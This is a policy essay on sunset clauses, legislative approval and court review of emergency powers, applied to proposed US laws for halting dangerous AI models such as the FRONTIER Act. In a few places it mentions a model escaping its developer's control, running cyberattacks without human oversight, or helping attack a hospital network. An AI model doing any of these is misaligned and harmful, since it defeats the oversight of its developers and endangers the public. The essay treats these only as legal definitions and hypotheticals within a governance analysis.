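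The reply works less well for Ackerman's scheme. He was writing about powers such as detention without trial, where the terrorist threat usually recedes and the larger risk is that the powers remain. A dangerous AI model doesn't become safer after six months. Its developer would have to persuade only 21 senators to get it back into service, and would have the money and motive to try. An ordinary law would be a slow remedy, since most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

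Requiring larger majorities for successive renewals seems better suited to powers used against the public, such as shutting down networks or freezing accounts, than to an order keeping one company's model offline. For such an order, a simple majority and a guaranteed vote are probably enough. The guarantee stops a committee chair or party leader from ending the order by keeping the renewal vote off the agenda.

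### When the legislature cannot meet

An attack or an epidemic could keep legislators away from the capital, and a needed power might then lapse only because nobody was there to renew it. Several countries deal with this by requiring the legislature to assemble. In Britain, if Parliament is in recess when ministers make emergency regulations, it must meet within five days. Canada's Parliament must meet within seven.

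Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, if an armed attack "or another national emergency" makes Congress physically unable to convene, the 30 days begin only when it next meets. This pause keeps a needed power in force, but it brings back the danger seen in Seoul. The bill doesn't specify who decides that Congress is unable to meet or set a maximum length for the pause, so a president who kept members out of the Capitol could argue that the 30 days had not begun. A fixed limit on the pause would remove most of the temptation to keep members out, as would a rule letting them vote remotely, which the House allowed by proxy from 2020 until early 2023.

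The 30 days keep running during an ordinary recess. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader can call members back only if both minority leaders agree, so any one of the four could keep members away until the emergency expired. The change from one Congress to the next could also delay approval past the deadline. If a president declared an AI emergency on 10 December, the 30 days would end on 9 January. Any pending resolution would lapse when the old Congress ended in the first days of January, and a committee of the new Congress could hold its replacement for ten days, longer than the emergency had left.

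## What sunset clauses have done in practice

An approval rule puts a time limit on a declaration. A legislature can also put a time limit on the law that grants the powers, using a sunset clause that ends the law on a set date unless the legislature extends it. When a declaration expires, the official can usually sign a new one the next day because the law behind it is still in force, but once the law itself expires, only the legislature can restore the powers.

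American emergency law puts time limits on declarations and on the statutes that grant powers, but seldom on both together. Declarations under the NEA expire every year, but the NEA and IEEPA are permanent, so presidents never have to ask Congress to renew those powers. A president needs no declaration to use the DPA, but most of that act expires unless Congress extends it.

Measures that officials take under a law don't always end when it expires. Many temporary laws contain a savings clause, which keeps existing contracts, investigations or orders going after the law lapses. The end date of a restriction on an AI model could therefore depend on that clause as well as on the law's expiry date.

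### Routine extension of the Defense Production Act

The DPA has had a sunset clause since Congress passed it in September 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 extensions of the act, or about one every 17 months.

Congress did use a deadline to cut the act down in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, when it let four of the act's seven titles expire. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists these as the powers to requisition property, to set prices and wage ceilings, to settle labour disputes, and to control consumer and property loans. They were the parts that ordinary people were most likely to notice. President Eisenhower had begun lifting wage and price controls that February, so the government was no longer trying to keep them.

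Later Congresses mostly made the act broader. In 1950 "national defense" covered the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defence. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009, the last two in laws that also extended the act. A bill in the present Congress would add housing. The sunset clause may well have helped the act to grow, because members try to attach their amendments to bills that have to pass, such as renewals.

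The act's budget has grown too, and so has the number of people with a stake in keeping it. Congress gave the act's fund $952 million over the ten fiscal years to 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Oversight has not kept up. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that at least a dozen agencies use the act's powers, while two committees of Congress have sole jurisdiction over it. Congress had not yet scheduled any hearings on extending the act when the group reviewed it ahead of its September 2025 expiry.

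### The lapses of 1990 and 2025

The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. The first lapse covered the entire Gulf War. The military managed without the act because President George H. W. Bush signed an order in January 1991 that drew on other statutes, including the law on military conscription, to put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. The episode is therefore reassuring only about lapses where the government has another law it can use.

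A long extension of the act ran out on 30 September 2025, just as a budget dispute, mainly over health insurance subsidies, shut down the government. The act stayed lapsed until 12 November, when the president signed the law that reopened the government (date from Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025).

Since then Congress has kept the act alive with short extensions:

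| Signed | Law that carried the extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Law ending the government shutdown | 30 January 2026 |
| 18 December 2025 | Annual defence authorisation act | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Stopgap spending law | 11 December 2026 |

The second signing date comes from Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, and the third from the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

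The DPA now expires on 11 December 2026. The latest extension is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) that replaces one date with another. It appears between provisions on a food aid programme and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The Senate passed the whole package by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Members wanted to keep the government open, so those margins are not evidence of what they think about the DPA.

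A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks expires on the same day. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035 through this year's defence authorisation bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The government would probably want both laws in an AI emergency, and a dispute over spending could cause them to lapse together.

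If the DPA lapses, the president loses the Title I powers that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The government also loses the power to demand information, which was the basis for the safety test reports described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). A few provisions have no sunset. One lets the government block foreign purchases of American companies, and another lets companies coordinate under voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. A president could still ask AI developers to work together against a threat, but could not use the act to compel them.

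The effect of a lapse on an order already in force is less certain. The act's savings clause protects contracts and other obligations that the government entered into before the lapse, such as a purchase of ammunition. It was not written for an order restricting what a company may do with an AI model, so a developer would have a good argument that such an order ended with the act.

### The bill to modernise the act

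Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act in February 2026. The U.S. Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 4 March and sent it to the full House on 15 April, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

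The bill has little time left. Congress's stopgap runs out a week before the scheduled adjournment, as the American Public Power Association pointed out. The bill's supporters could still attach it to a larger law, but otherwise they will have to start again in January under Democratic majorities.

The bill would extend the act to 30 September 2031 and change when a president can use its Title I powers. At present the president can use them whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", although he must also find that the material is scarce and critical. Under the bill he could use them only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict use of the powers.

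The restriction would probably be loose for AI. A president could rely on the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks or quickly declare a new one. But the president would still have to name an emergency, and the power would then depend on a declaration that expires each year. The existing scarcity requirement might be the bigger obstacle, since a developer can copy an AI model at almost no cost.

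The Congressional Research Service notes that short extensions can give members more time to consider changes, but so far that hasn't happened. A committee reviewed the act and agreed unanimously on a result, and the House then passed a one-sentence extension without taking up the review.

### How the PATRIOT Act became mostly permanent

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the 11 September attacks, to widen the government's surveillance powers. Some members, including the House Republican leader Dick Armey, insisted on an end date for the most contentious powers. Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

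The review that followed was serious. Committees held many hearings, a bipartisan group of senators blocked the first renewal bill, and Congress needed two short extensions to finish. In March 2006 it added some safeguards, made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, and set a new end date for the other two. One of these allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records.

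Congress extended those two several times without changing much. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, they lapsed for about a day before Congress passed a law that restored them and banned the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020. The Justice Department's inspector general had recently found serious errors in FBI surveillance applications, the two houses passed different bills, and President Trump threatened a veto. Congress never renewed them, although a savings clause let the FBI keep using the powers in investigations it had already begun.

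Congress made 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary powers permanent at the first deadline, in 2006, but this was not a plain failure of sunset clauses, because Congress had little evidence of abuse at the time. The damaging facts came out seven years later, when only the provisions that still had an end date were due for another vote. Congress could have amended the others at any time, but nothing required it to try.

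### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. This collection also picks up the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and critics object most to the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. Congress has never made section 702 permanent. It renewed the law for five years in 2012 and for six in January 2018.

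The 2024 renewal was much closer. An amendment requiring a warrant before the FBI searched for an American's messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212, and members agreed to extend the law for only two years. The approaching deadline had probably already influenced the FBI. It had tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans' information fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 120,000 in the year after. Criticism from the court that supervises the programme also contributed, but officials relied heavily on the new figures when they asked Congress for the renewal.

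The next deadline came in April 2026. On 30 April the Senate introduced an extension and passed it by voice vote. The House approved it by 261 to 111 after forty minutes of debate, and it became law the same day, so members had little chance to reconsider anything.

Section 702 also shows how a savings clause can weaken the effect of a deadline. The court approves certifications for the surveillance a year at a time, and each stays valid until its own expiry date even if the law lapses first. In April 2024 the court had just approved a new set, so the government could have continued collecting into 2025 without a vote. A clause like this prevents an accidental interruption, but it also removes much of the pressure to finish a review on time.

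### France's law of 2017

The state of emergency that France declared after the Paris attacks expired on 1 November 2017, as President Emmanuel Macron had promised. Two days earlier he had signed a bill that put modified versions of the emergency's main powers into ordinary law. The National Assembly had backed it by 415 votes to 127.

The law lets officials set up security zones around public events, close places of worship that encourage terrorism, restrict the movements of suspects and search homes. Some of these powers are milder than the emergency versions. During the emergency, officials could confine a person at home for up to 12 hours a day, but now they must leave a suspect free to move at least within the local municipality. Police now need a judge's approval before a search. Officials can also use the powers only to prevent terrorism, whereas in 2015 they used emergency house arrest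 on environmental activists before the Paris climate conference.

Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them by seven months during the pandemic, and made them permanent, with some amendments, in July 2021. Officials still hold much of the power the emergency gave them, even though every deadline worked as written.

This is close to what Goitein recommends when a crisis has changed the world permanently, and the French version also involves judges, though critics called it the normalisation of the emergency. The French law deserves criticism more for how people came to accept it than for being permanent. After two years of emergency searches, searches with a judge's approval seemed moderate, although the same proposal would have seemed like a large new power before November 2015.

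### The argument for temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen gave the best-known defence of temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature facing a newly discovered risk has to act before it knows much. If it passes a permanent law that turns out badly, the law's supporters can block repeal, which is usually easier than passing legislation. A temporary law lets the legislature decide in stages, with better information at the second, and requires supporters to win a majority again to keep it.

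Sofia Ranchordás, a scholar of public law, extends this to new technology in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She separates sunset clauses from experimental laws, which test a rule on a limited scale for a fixed time and then require an evaluation. Both let lawmakers act despite uncertainty, but she stresses that the evaluation matters as much as the end date. That seems right, because in Gersen's account the second decision is better only if somebody has collected the information by then, and an end date alone doesn't make anyone collect it.

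One objection to sunset clauses is that they make bad laws easier to pass. A doubtful member can vote for a sweeping power on the assurance that it is temporary, and may never get a good chance to reverse the vote. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000. No one can know whether Parliament would have passed a permanent version in 1974, but the word "temporary" in the title probably helped the Act pass.

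Temporary laws also help legislators raise campaign money. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that expiring tax breaks let members of Congress collect donations from the same lobbyists at each renewal, and make tax cuts look cheaper than they are. AI companies would have the same reason to donate whenever a government power over their products came up for renewal.

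The most common complaint is that renewal becomes routine, with little real review. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), Emily Berman doubted that end dates on American security powers had led to the reconsideration they were meant to prompt. American states have used sunset clauses on a larger scale, though for government agencies rather than emergency powers. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 36 states had adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Many states decided that the reviews took too much of legislators' time to be worthwhile.

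### When a review was real

Texas kept its sunset system, which has abolished around 40 agencies since 1977. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own permanent staff, studies each agency well before its end date and publishes recommendations, so legislators have an independent report when they vote. Independent information was also decisive for section 215, but in 2013 it came from a leak. Audits are more dependable because legislatures can plan for them. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to examine the FBI's use of several powers, and in 2007 he reported widespread misuse of letters demanding customer records.

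Legislators also need to be able to change the powers when they vote. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year sunset, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether its temporary provisions should continue. But members had to accept or reject all the provisions together. Rejecting the police power to detain infectious people would also have ended changes to sick pay. In September 2020, after a debate limited to 90 minutes, the Commons kept the provisions by 330 votes to 24. The US Congress had more choice in 2006 and 2015, because it was considering surveillance bills and could keep one provision while rewriting another. In September 2026, members of Congress could vote against the DPA only by voting against funding the government.

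A government that controls the legislature can usually keep its emergency powers even after a thorough review. After the attacks of 2001, Canada allowed police, for five years, to arrest people to prevent a terrorist attack and to compel witnesses to answer questions before a judge. In February 2007, under a Conservative government without a majority, the Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending these powers. The Liberals, who had introduced them, voted against the extension.

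The Canadian vote is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Police had never used the power of preventive arrest, and prosecutors had sought a compulsory hearing only once, so members gave up little by letting both powers lapse, much as Congress gave up little when it let price controls lapse in 1953. Parliament brought the powers back in 2013. By contrast, an order keeping a dangerous AI model offline would be in use on the day of the vote, and members would have to decide whether to put the model back into service.

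## Courts and repeated declarations

When a legislature neither ends an emergency nor lets the underlying law expire, people affected by the emergency powers can still ask a court to block their use. The US Supreme Court accepted a century ago that judges may examine whether an emergency is over, but judges hardly ever do so for a national emergency. They have been firmer with governors who tried to avoid an expiry date by declaring the same emergency again.

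### Can a court find that an emergency has ended?

The First World War left Washington short of housing, and in October 1919 Congress imposed rent controls on the city. The Supreme Court upheld them as an emergency measure. In May 1922 Congress re-enacted the controls for two more years, declaring that the emergency still existed. An official commission cut the rents at one apartment house, and the owners sued, arguing that the emergency had ended by 1922. The lower courts dismissed the case without examining the evidence.

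The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). It held that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate if the emergency ends or the facts change, and that courts could examine whether this had happened even though Congress had declared otherwise. The justices found the owners' claim at least plausible from what they knew of conditions in Washington. But the case depended on conditions at particular dates in the past, so they sent it back for a trial court to gather the facts, without finding that the emergency was over.

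The rule applies only when a law would be invalid without an emergency, as judges then thought rent control would be. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has let legislatures regulate business in ordinary times, so few economic laws now need an emergency to justify them. An AI developer could still use *Chastleton* if an order limited a constitutional right. The developer might argue, for example, that publishing a model's weights is speech. If a court agreed, the government would need a strong reason for the restriction, and the court could ask whether that reason still held.

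### Why judges rarely question a national emergency

The NEA doesn't define a national emergency, so judges have no legal test for whether one exists. Many of the other statutes leave the decision to the president's judgement, and most declarations concern foreign affairs, where judges are especially reluctant to overrule a president. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld President Nixon's surcharge on imports. It remarked that courts would not normally review the political questions involved in declaring or continuing an emergency, but would review what a president did under one.

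In 1931 the governor of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil field and limited oil production there. According to the opinion in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), reproduced by FindLaw, a federal court heard evidence from both sides. The Supreme Court treated the governor's decision that he needed troops as conclusive, but it held that judges could review his orders, and it upheld an injunction against the production limits.

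Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs at all (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). This ruling, too, concerned the limits of a power, and it did not depend on whether either emergency was genuine. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and imposed tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. After the ruling he dropped those tariffs but kept the emergency in force (Leadership Now Project, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

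A developer challenging an emergency order would therefore probably do better to argue that the statute doesn't allow the order than to deny that there is an emergency. Winning that argument would put its model back into service, but the declaration would survive, and the president could try again under another statute.

### The Canadian rulings

Canadian judges have gone further. Two civil liberties groups and several individuals challenged Trudeau's February 2022 emergency declaration, and in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled it unreasonable and unlawful. The court held that it could review the declaration even though the Emergencies Act already provides for a parliamentary committee and an inquiry, according to the law firm Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024). All three appeal judges agreed in January 2026. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026),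 on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, called this "quite remarkable", because judges in countries with Britain's legal tradition have usually deferred to governments on emergencies.

The judges could do this because Parliament had given them a test to apply. Under the old War Measures Act, a proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that an emergency existed, which left courts nothing to review. The bill that replaced it in 1988 at first let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. Parliament changed this to a belief "on reasonable grounds", and the minister responsible explained that the new wording would let people challenge a declaration in court. The act also defines a public order emergency as a situation that involves a threat to national security, such as serious violence for a political purpose, and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

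In *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal said that the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the statutory conditions exist, but much less freedom in deciding whether they exist. The court added that the government's case for more freedom might well have succeeded if Parliament had not defined an emergency.

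Much of the evidence against the government came from its own files. Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests were not a threat to national security as the law defines it. The country's top civil servant asked for a second assessment, but the prime minister declared the emergency before anyone had written one. The memo advising him to do so included a caveat that its legal conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". The head of the federal police had also advised that officers had not yet used all their existing powers. The judges found one clear threat of serious violence, at an Alberta border crossing where police had seized guns and ammunition, but police had largely dealt with it before the declaration. The judges did not count the economic damage from blocked borders as violence.

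Some of these documents became public through Rouleau's inquiry, so an inquiry after an emergency can also supply evidence for a lawsuit. Rouleau's job was to find out what had happened, so his view that the government had met the threshold did not bind the judges, who had to decide whether it had acted lawfully.

These rulings concern how an emergency began, and they came far too late to end it. The emergency lasted nine days, but the first judgment came almost two years later and the appeal judgment almost four. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 22 October), so the law could still change. But the act requires reasonable grounds for extending an emergency as well as for declaring one. In a longer emergency, a court could use the same test to decide whether the danger had continued.

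### Declaring the same emergency again

An expiry date achieves little if the official can declare the same emergency again. During the pandemic, courts in Michigan and Wisconsin had to decide whether governors could do this, because both states' laws required the legislature to approve any extension.

Michigan's Emergency Management Act of 1976 limits an emergency to 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approve more. In April 2020 Governor Gretchen Whitmer asked to extend the COVID-19 emergency by 70 days, but the legislature extended it only to 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency and immediately declared it again for the same reason. She also relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit.

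All seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court held that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not redeclare the same emergency under the 1976 law to get past its 28-day limit (*In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*, 2020). Justice Stephen Markman wrote in the lead opinion that this would make the limit "a nullity". Whitmer argued that the law obliged her to declare an emergency whenever one existed, but Markman held, for the same reason, that this duty applied only once for each emergency. She also argued that the limit was an unlawful legislative veto of the kind struck down in *INS v. Chadha*. Markman answered that a time limit isn't a veto, and that *Chadha* itself had accepted such limits.

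A four-to-three majority struck down the 1945 law because it gave the governor very broad powers for as long as she chose, with little guidance beyond a requirement that her orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, dissenting, thought those standards were as precise as the subject allowed. Justice Richard Bernstein would have left people to challenge individual orders instead.

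None of the justices said that the emergency was over, and the time limit did not depend on whether the danger had passed. Markman rejected the plaintiffs' argument that something lasting more than six months could not be an emergency. He said that "an emergency is an emergency for as long as it persists as an emergency" and compared the epidemic to a fire that burns for months.

Wisconsin limits emergencies to 60 days, and the legislature can revoke one earlier. Governor Tony Evers declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, which lapsed in May. He declared another in July, after 79 days without one, and a third in September before the second had run out. On 4 February 2021 the legislature revoked the emergency then in force, and Evers declared a new one later that day, according to the Wisconsin Legislature (2021). The legislature's *Non-Party Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2021) counted the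 new one as his sixth.

In *Fabick v. Evers* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled four to three against Governor Tony Evers, who had declared repeated emergencies over COVID-19. Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote that a governor may not declare a second emergency over the same "enabling condition", here the disease itself, without the legislature's approval. Evers argued that each declaration responded to new circumstances, such as a summer surge or the return of students. Hagedorn thought that a governor could always find some change since last month, and that accepting such changes would remove the law's time limit.

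Justice Ann Walsh Bradley argued in dissent that the law covers each "occurrence" of an illness, and that a sharp new rise in infections is a new occurrence. Confirmed cases had risen from 18,543 on 1 June to 51,049 on 29 July. She borrowed an example from the governor's brief, in which heavy rain causes a flood and, two months later, a dam break. She said that on the majority's reading, the governor could not declare an emergency over the dam because the rain had caused both. Governors might also delay a declaration in case they needed it more later.

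Hagedorn has the better argument about the pandemic, which continued between declarations, but Bradley's objection matters more for AI. A model might pass its tests after an emergency order ends and then, two months later, help someone attack a hospital network. The same model would be behind both the original order and the attack, but few people would want officials to be powerless until the legislature voted.

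### What the law needs to specify

The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap by barring successive provisional orders, and the ARTICLE ONE Act by barring a new declaration over "the same circumstances". That phrase could mean the same model, the same dangerous ability in any model, or AI in general. A workable rule might allow a second declaration only if officials cited, in writing, an event that happened or evidence they obtained after the first had ended. A new version number would not be enough, and neither would a gap in time, since the 79-day gap in Wisconsin made no difference to the majority.

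The law also has to settle who can sue. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let Fabick challenge the declarations as a taxpayer because the state had spent public money deploying the National Guard under them. The dissent objected that the federal government had since agreed to cover the whole cost. Federal courts are stricter and generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. The developer of a restricted model could easily show one, but it might prefer not to sue a government that buys its products, so its customers should be able to sue as well. People put at risk when officials lift an order too early would have more trouble, because they could usually point only to a harm that had not yet happened. Litigation would therefore mostly push towards ending restrictions.

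A law that defines the emergency and requires "reasonable grounds" gives a court a standard to apply, while a phrase such as "deems necessary" gives it very little. The burden of proof matters just as much, because the government holds most of the evidence. In Canada, the government had to justify its decision from the record. It told the appeal judges that soldiers lacked the training and equipment to clear the protests, but it had blacked out that part of the minutes. The judges refused to accept an explanation supplied afterwards. An AI law could put the same burden on the government at each renewal and let a judge see secret test results in private.

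### Should judges defer?

Governments answer that judges know less about a danger than officials do, cannot act as fast, and rule after the outcome is known. The Canadian government has told the Supreme Court that the lower courts engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Even the judge who first ruled against the declaration wrote of invoking the Emergencies Act, "Had I been at their tables at that time, I may have agreed."

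This is a good reason to defer in the first days of an emergency, but a much weaker one months later, when officials have had time to test the model and record what they found. A judge can also review a declaration without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The Canadian court asked whether the cabinet had evidence that met the legal test, and it accepted that ministers could not check every statute in a crisis. The Michigan and Wisconsin judges needed no scientific knowledge because they only had to read a time limit.

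The harder problem is getting a ruling quickly enough. The Michigan ruling came five months after the redeclaration, and the Wisconsin ruling eight months after the second declaration. AI developers can release several models in that time, and a company with its main product offline might not survive that long. A statute could require courts to decide within a few weeks. But a rushed court could wrongly rule for a developer, which could then publish its model's weights before an appeal court corrected the mistake.

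The Michigan Supreme Court refused a request to delay the effect of the Michigan ruling (*Midwest Institute of Health, PLLC v. Governor of Michigan*). The consequences were limited because many of the rules could continue under other laws, as Governor Whitmer had said in her office's *Statement from Governor Whitmer on Michigan Supreme Court Ruling on Emergency Powers* (2020). An AI emergency law might have no such fallback, so it would be safer to keep an emergency order in force for a short fixed period after a ruling against it, long enough for an urgent appeal or a vote in the legislature.

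## Time limits and rescission rules in US AI bills

Several bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would let the government restrict or halt AI development, but they differ widely in how a restriction would end. The FRONTIER Act sets a detailed timetable for each emergency order, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets none. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two broader pauses, one on building data centres and one on advanced AI, that would last until Congress or a new regulator acted. None of the four bills had become law by 5 December 2026.

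### Where the FRONTIER Act came from

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published in early June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and extended the law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). These were its main time limits, and neither concerned emergencies. Legal researcher Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) lists the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk, which include safety disclosures, incident reports and outside audits, but no power to halt a model.

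On 12 June, about a week after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors, two from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The bill kept the core of the draft and added an emergency power with time limits. It narrowed the ban on state laws but dropped its three-year limit, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

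### What the commerce secretary could order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things in that incident, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

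An order can restrict all or part of a model's use. The secretary could bar the public from using the model but let vetted security researchers continue, or forbid the developer to run it without a particular safeguard. The latter restriction would stop applying once the developer installed the safeguard, even before anyone rescinded the order. A cautious developer would still want a written rescission, because violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

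Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could fine-tune a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. But the rule also keeps a repaired version under the order until the secretary exempts it, so a developer that has fixed the fault depends heavily on the rescission rules.

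### The 45-day provisional order

The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the secretary normally notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order then ends within seven days of the decision. If a developer applied on day 1 and got a decision on day 20, it would no longer be under an order by day 27 unless the secretary had issued a final one.

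At the hearing, the secretary must give the developer the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. That standard is low, and the secretary chooses the hearing officer. Still, the developer would see the government's evidence within weeks and could later use it in court.

The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding on any hearing the developer has requested. If the department missed its deadline and the 45 days ran out, the model could go back into service. The bill bars the secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same developer over the same or substantially similar activity, unless it rests on "materially different" facts and circumstances.

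Judges in Michigan and Wisconsin had to infer a similar rule from statutes that did not state it. The bill's version also answers much of Justice Bradley's objection in the Wisconsin case, because an attack carried out with the model after its return would be a new fact. New evidence of an old fault is harder to fit under the rule. If testers discover in the fourth month that the model could have helped build a weapon all along, only the officials' knowledge has changed. A developer that reapplies for rescission may rely on facts that were "not reasonably available" the first time. The bill has no such wording for the secretary, but adding it would easily fix the problem.

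Courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a provisional order lapsed without a final one, no court could review the evidence for it, even if that evidence was weak and the order had kept a company's main product offline for six weeks.

### A worked timeline

Suppose the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and the secretary uses all the time the bill allows:

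| Day | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order | Congress must receive a copy within 3 days |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing | Last day to apply |
| 40 | The secretary decides against the developer and issues a final order | 30 days to decide; the provisional order would have lapsed on day 45 |
| 130 | First renewal | The final order lapses after 90 days without a new finding |
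| 220 | Second renewal | As above |
| 310 | Third renewal | As above |
| 400 | The order lapses unless the secretary renews it again | Congress must hear of a lapse within 7 days |

By day 400 the model would have been offline for about 13 months. Congress would have received the provisional order, the final order and three renewals without voting on any of them.

The developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington from day 40. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so the secretary would decide most technical disagreements.

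### Renewal without a vote

The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary. Before each renewal, the secretary must make a new written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The finding must include its factual basis and main reasons.

This is much stricter than the National Emergencies Act, under which presidents have renewed the 1979 Iran emergency with the same sentence every year. A commerce secretary who reused the previous finding would risk losing in court. Keeping a model offline for ten years would take about 40 findings, and the developer could challenge each one.

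The rule on technical evidence is weaker. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, and section 8 does not require it to publish any. A secretary who wanted an easy renewal would therefore have a reason not to publish them. The department can demand a new outside assessment at any time for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Section 8 has no equivalent for smaller companies, so a renewal against one of them might rest on tests that were months old.

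A renewal also brings no new hearing. The developer can go to court or apply for rescission, but the secretary bears the burden of proof only at the hearing on the provisional order. The government therefore has to prove its case in the first weeks, when it has had the least time to gather evidence, but not when it renews the order a year later. Extending the burden to renewals would be fairer, and would be little trouble for the government if its evidence was good.

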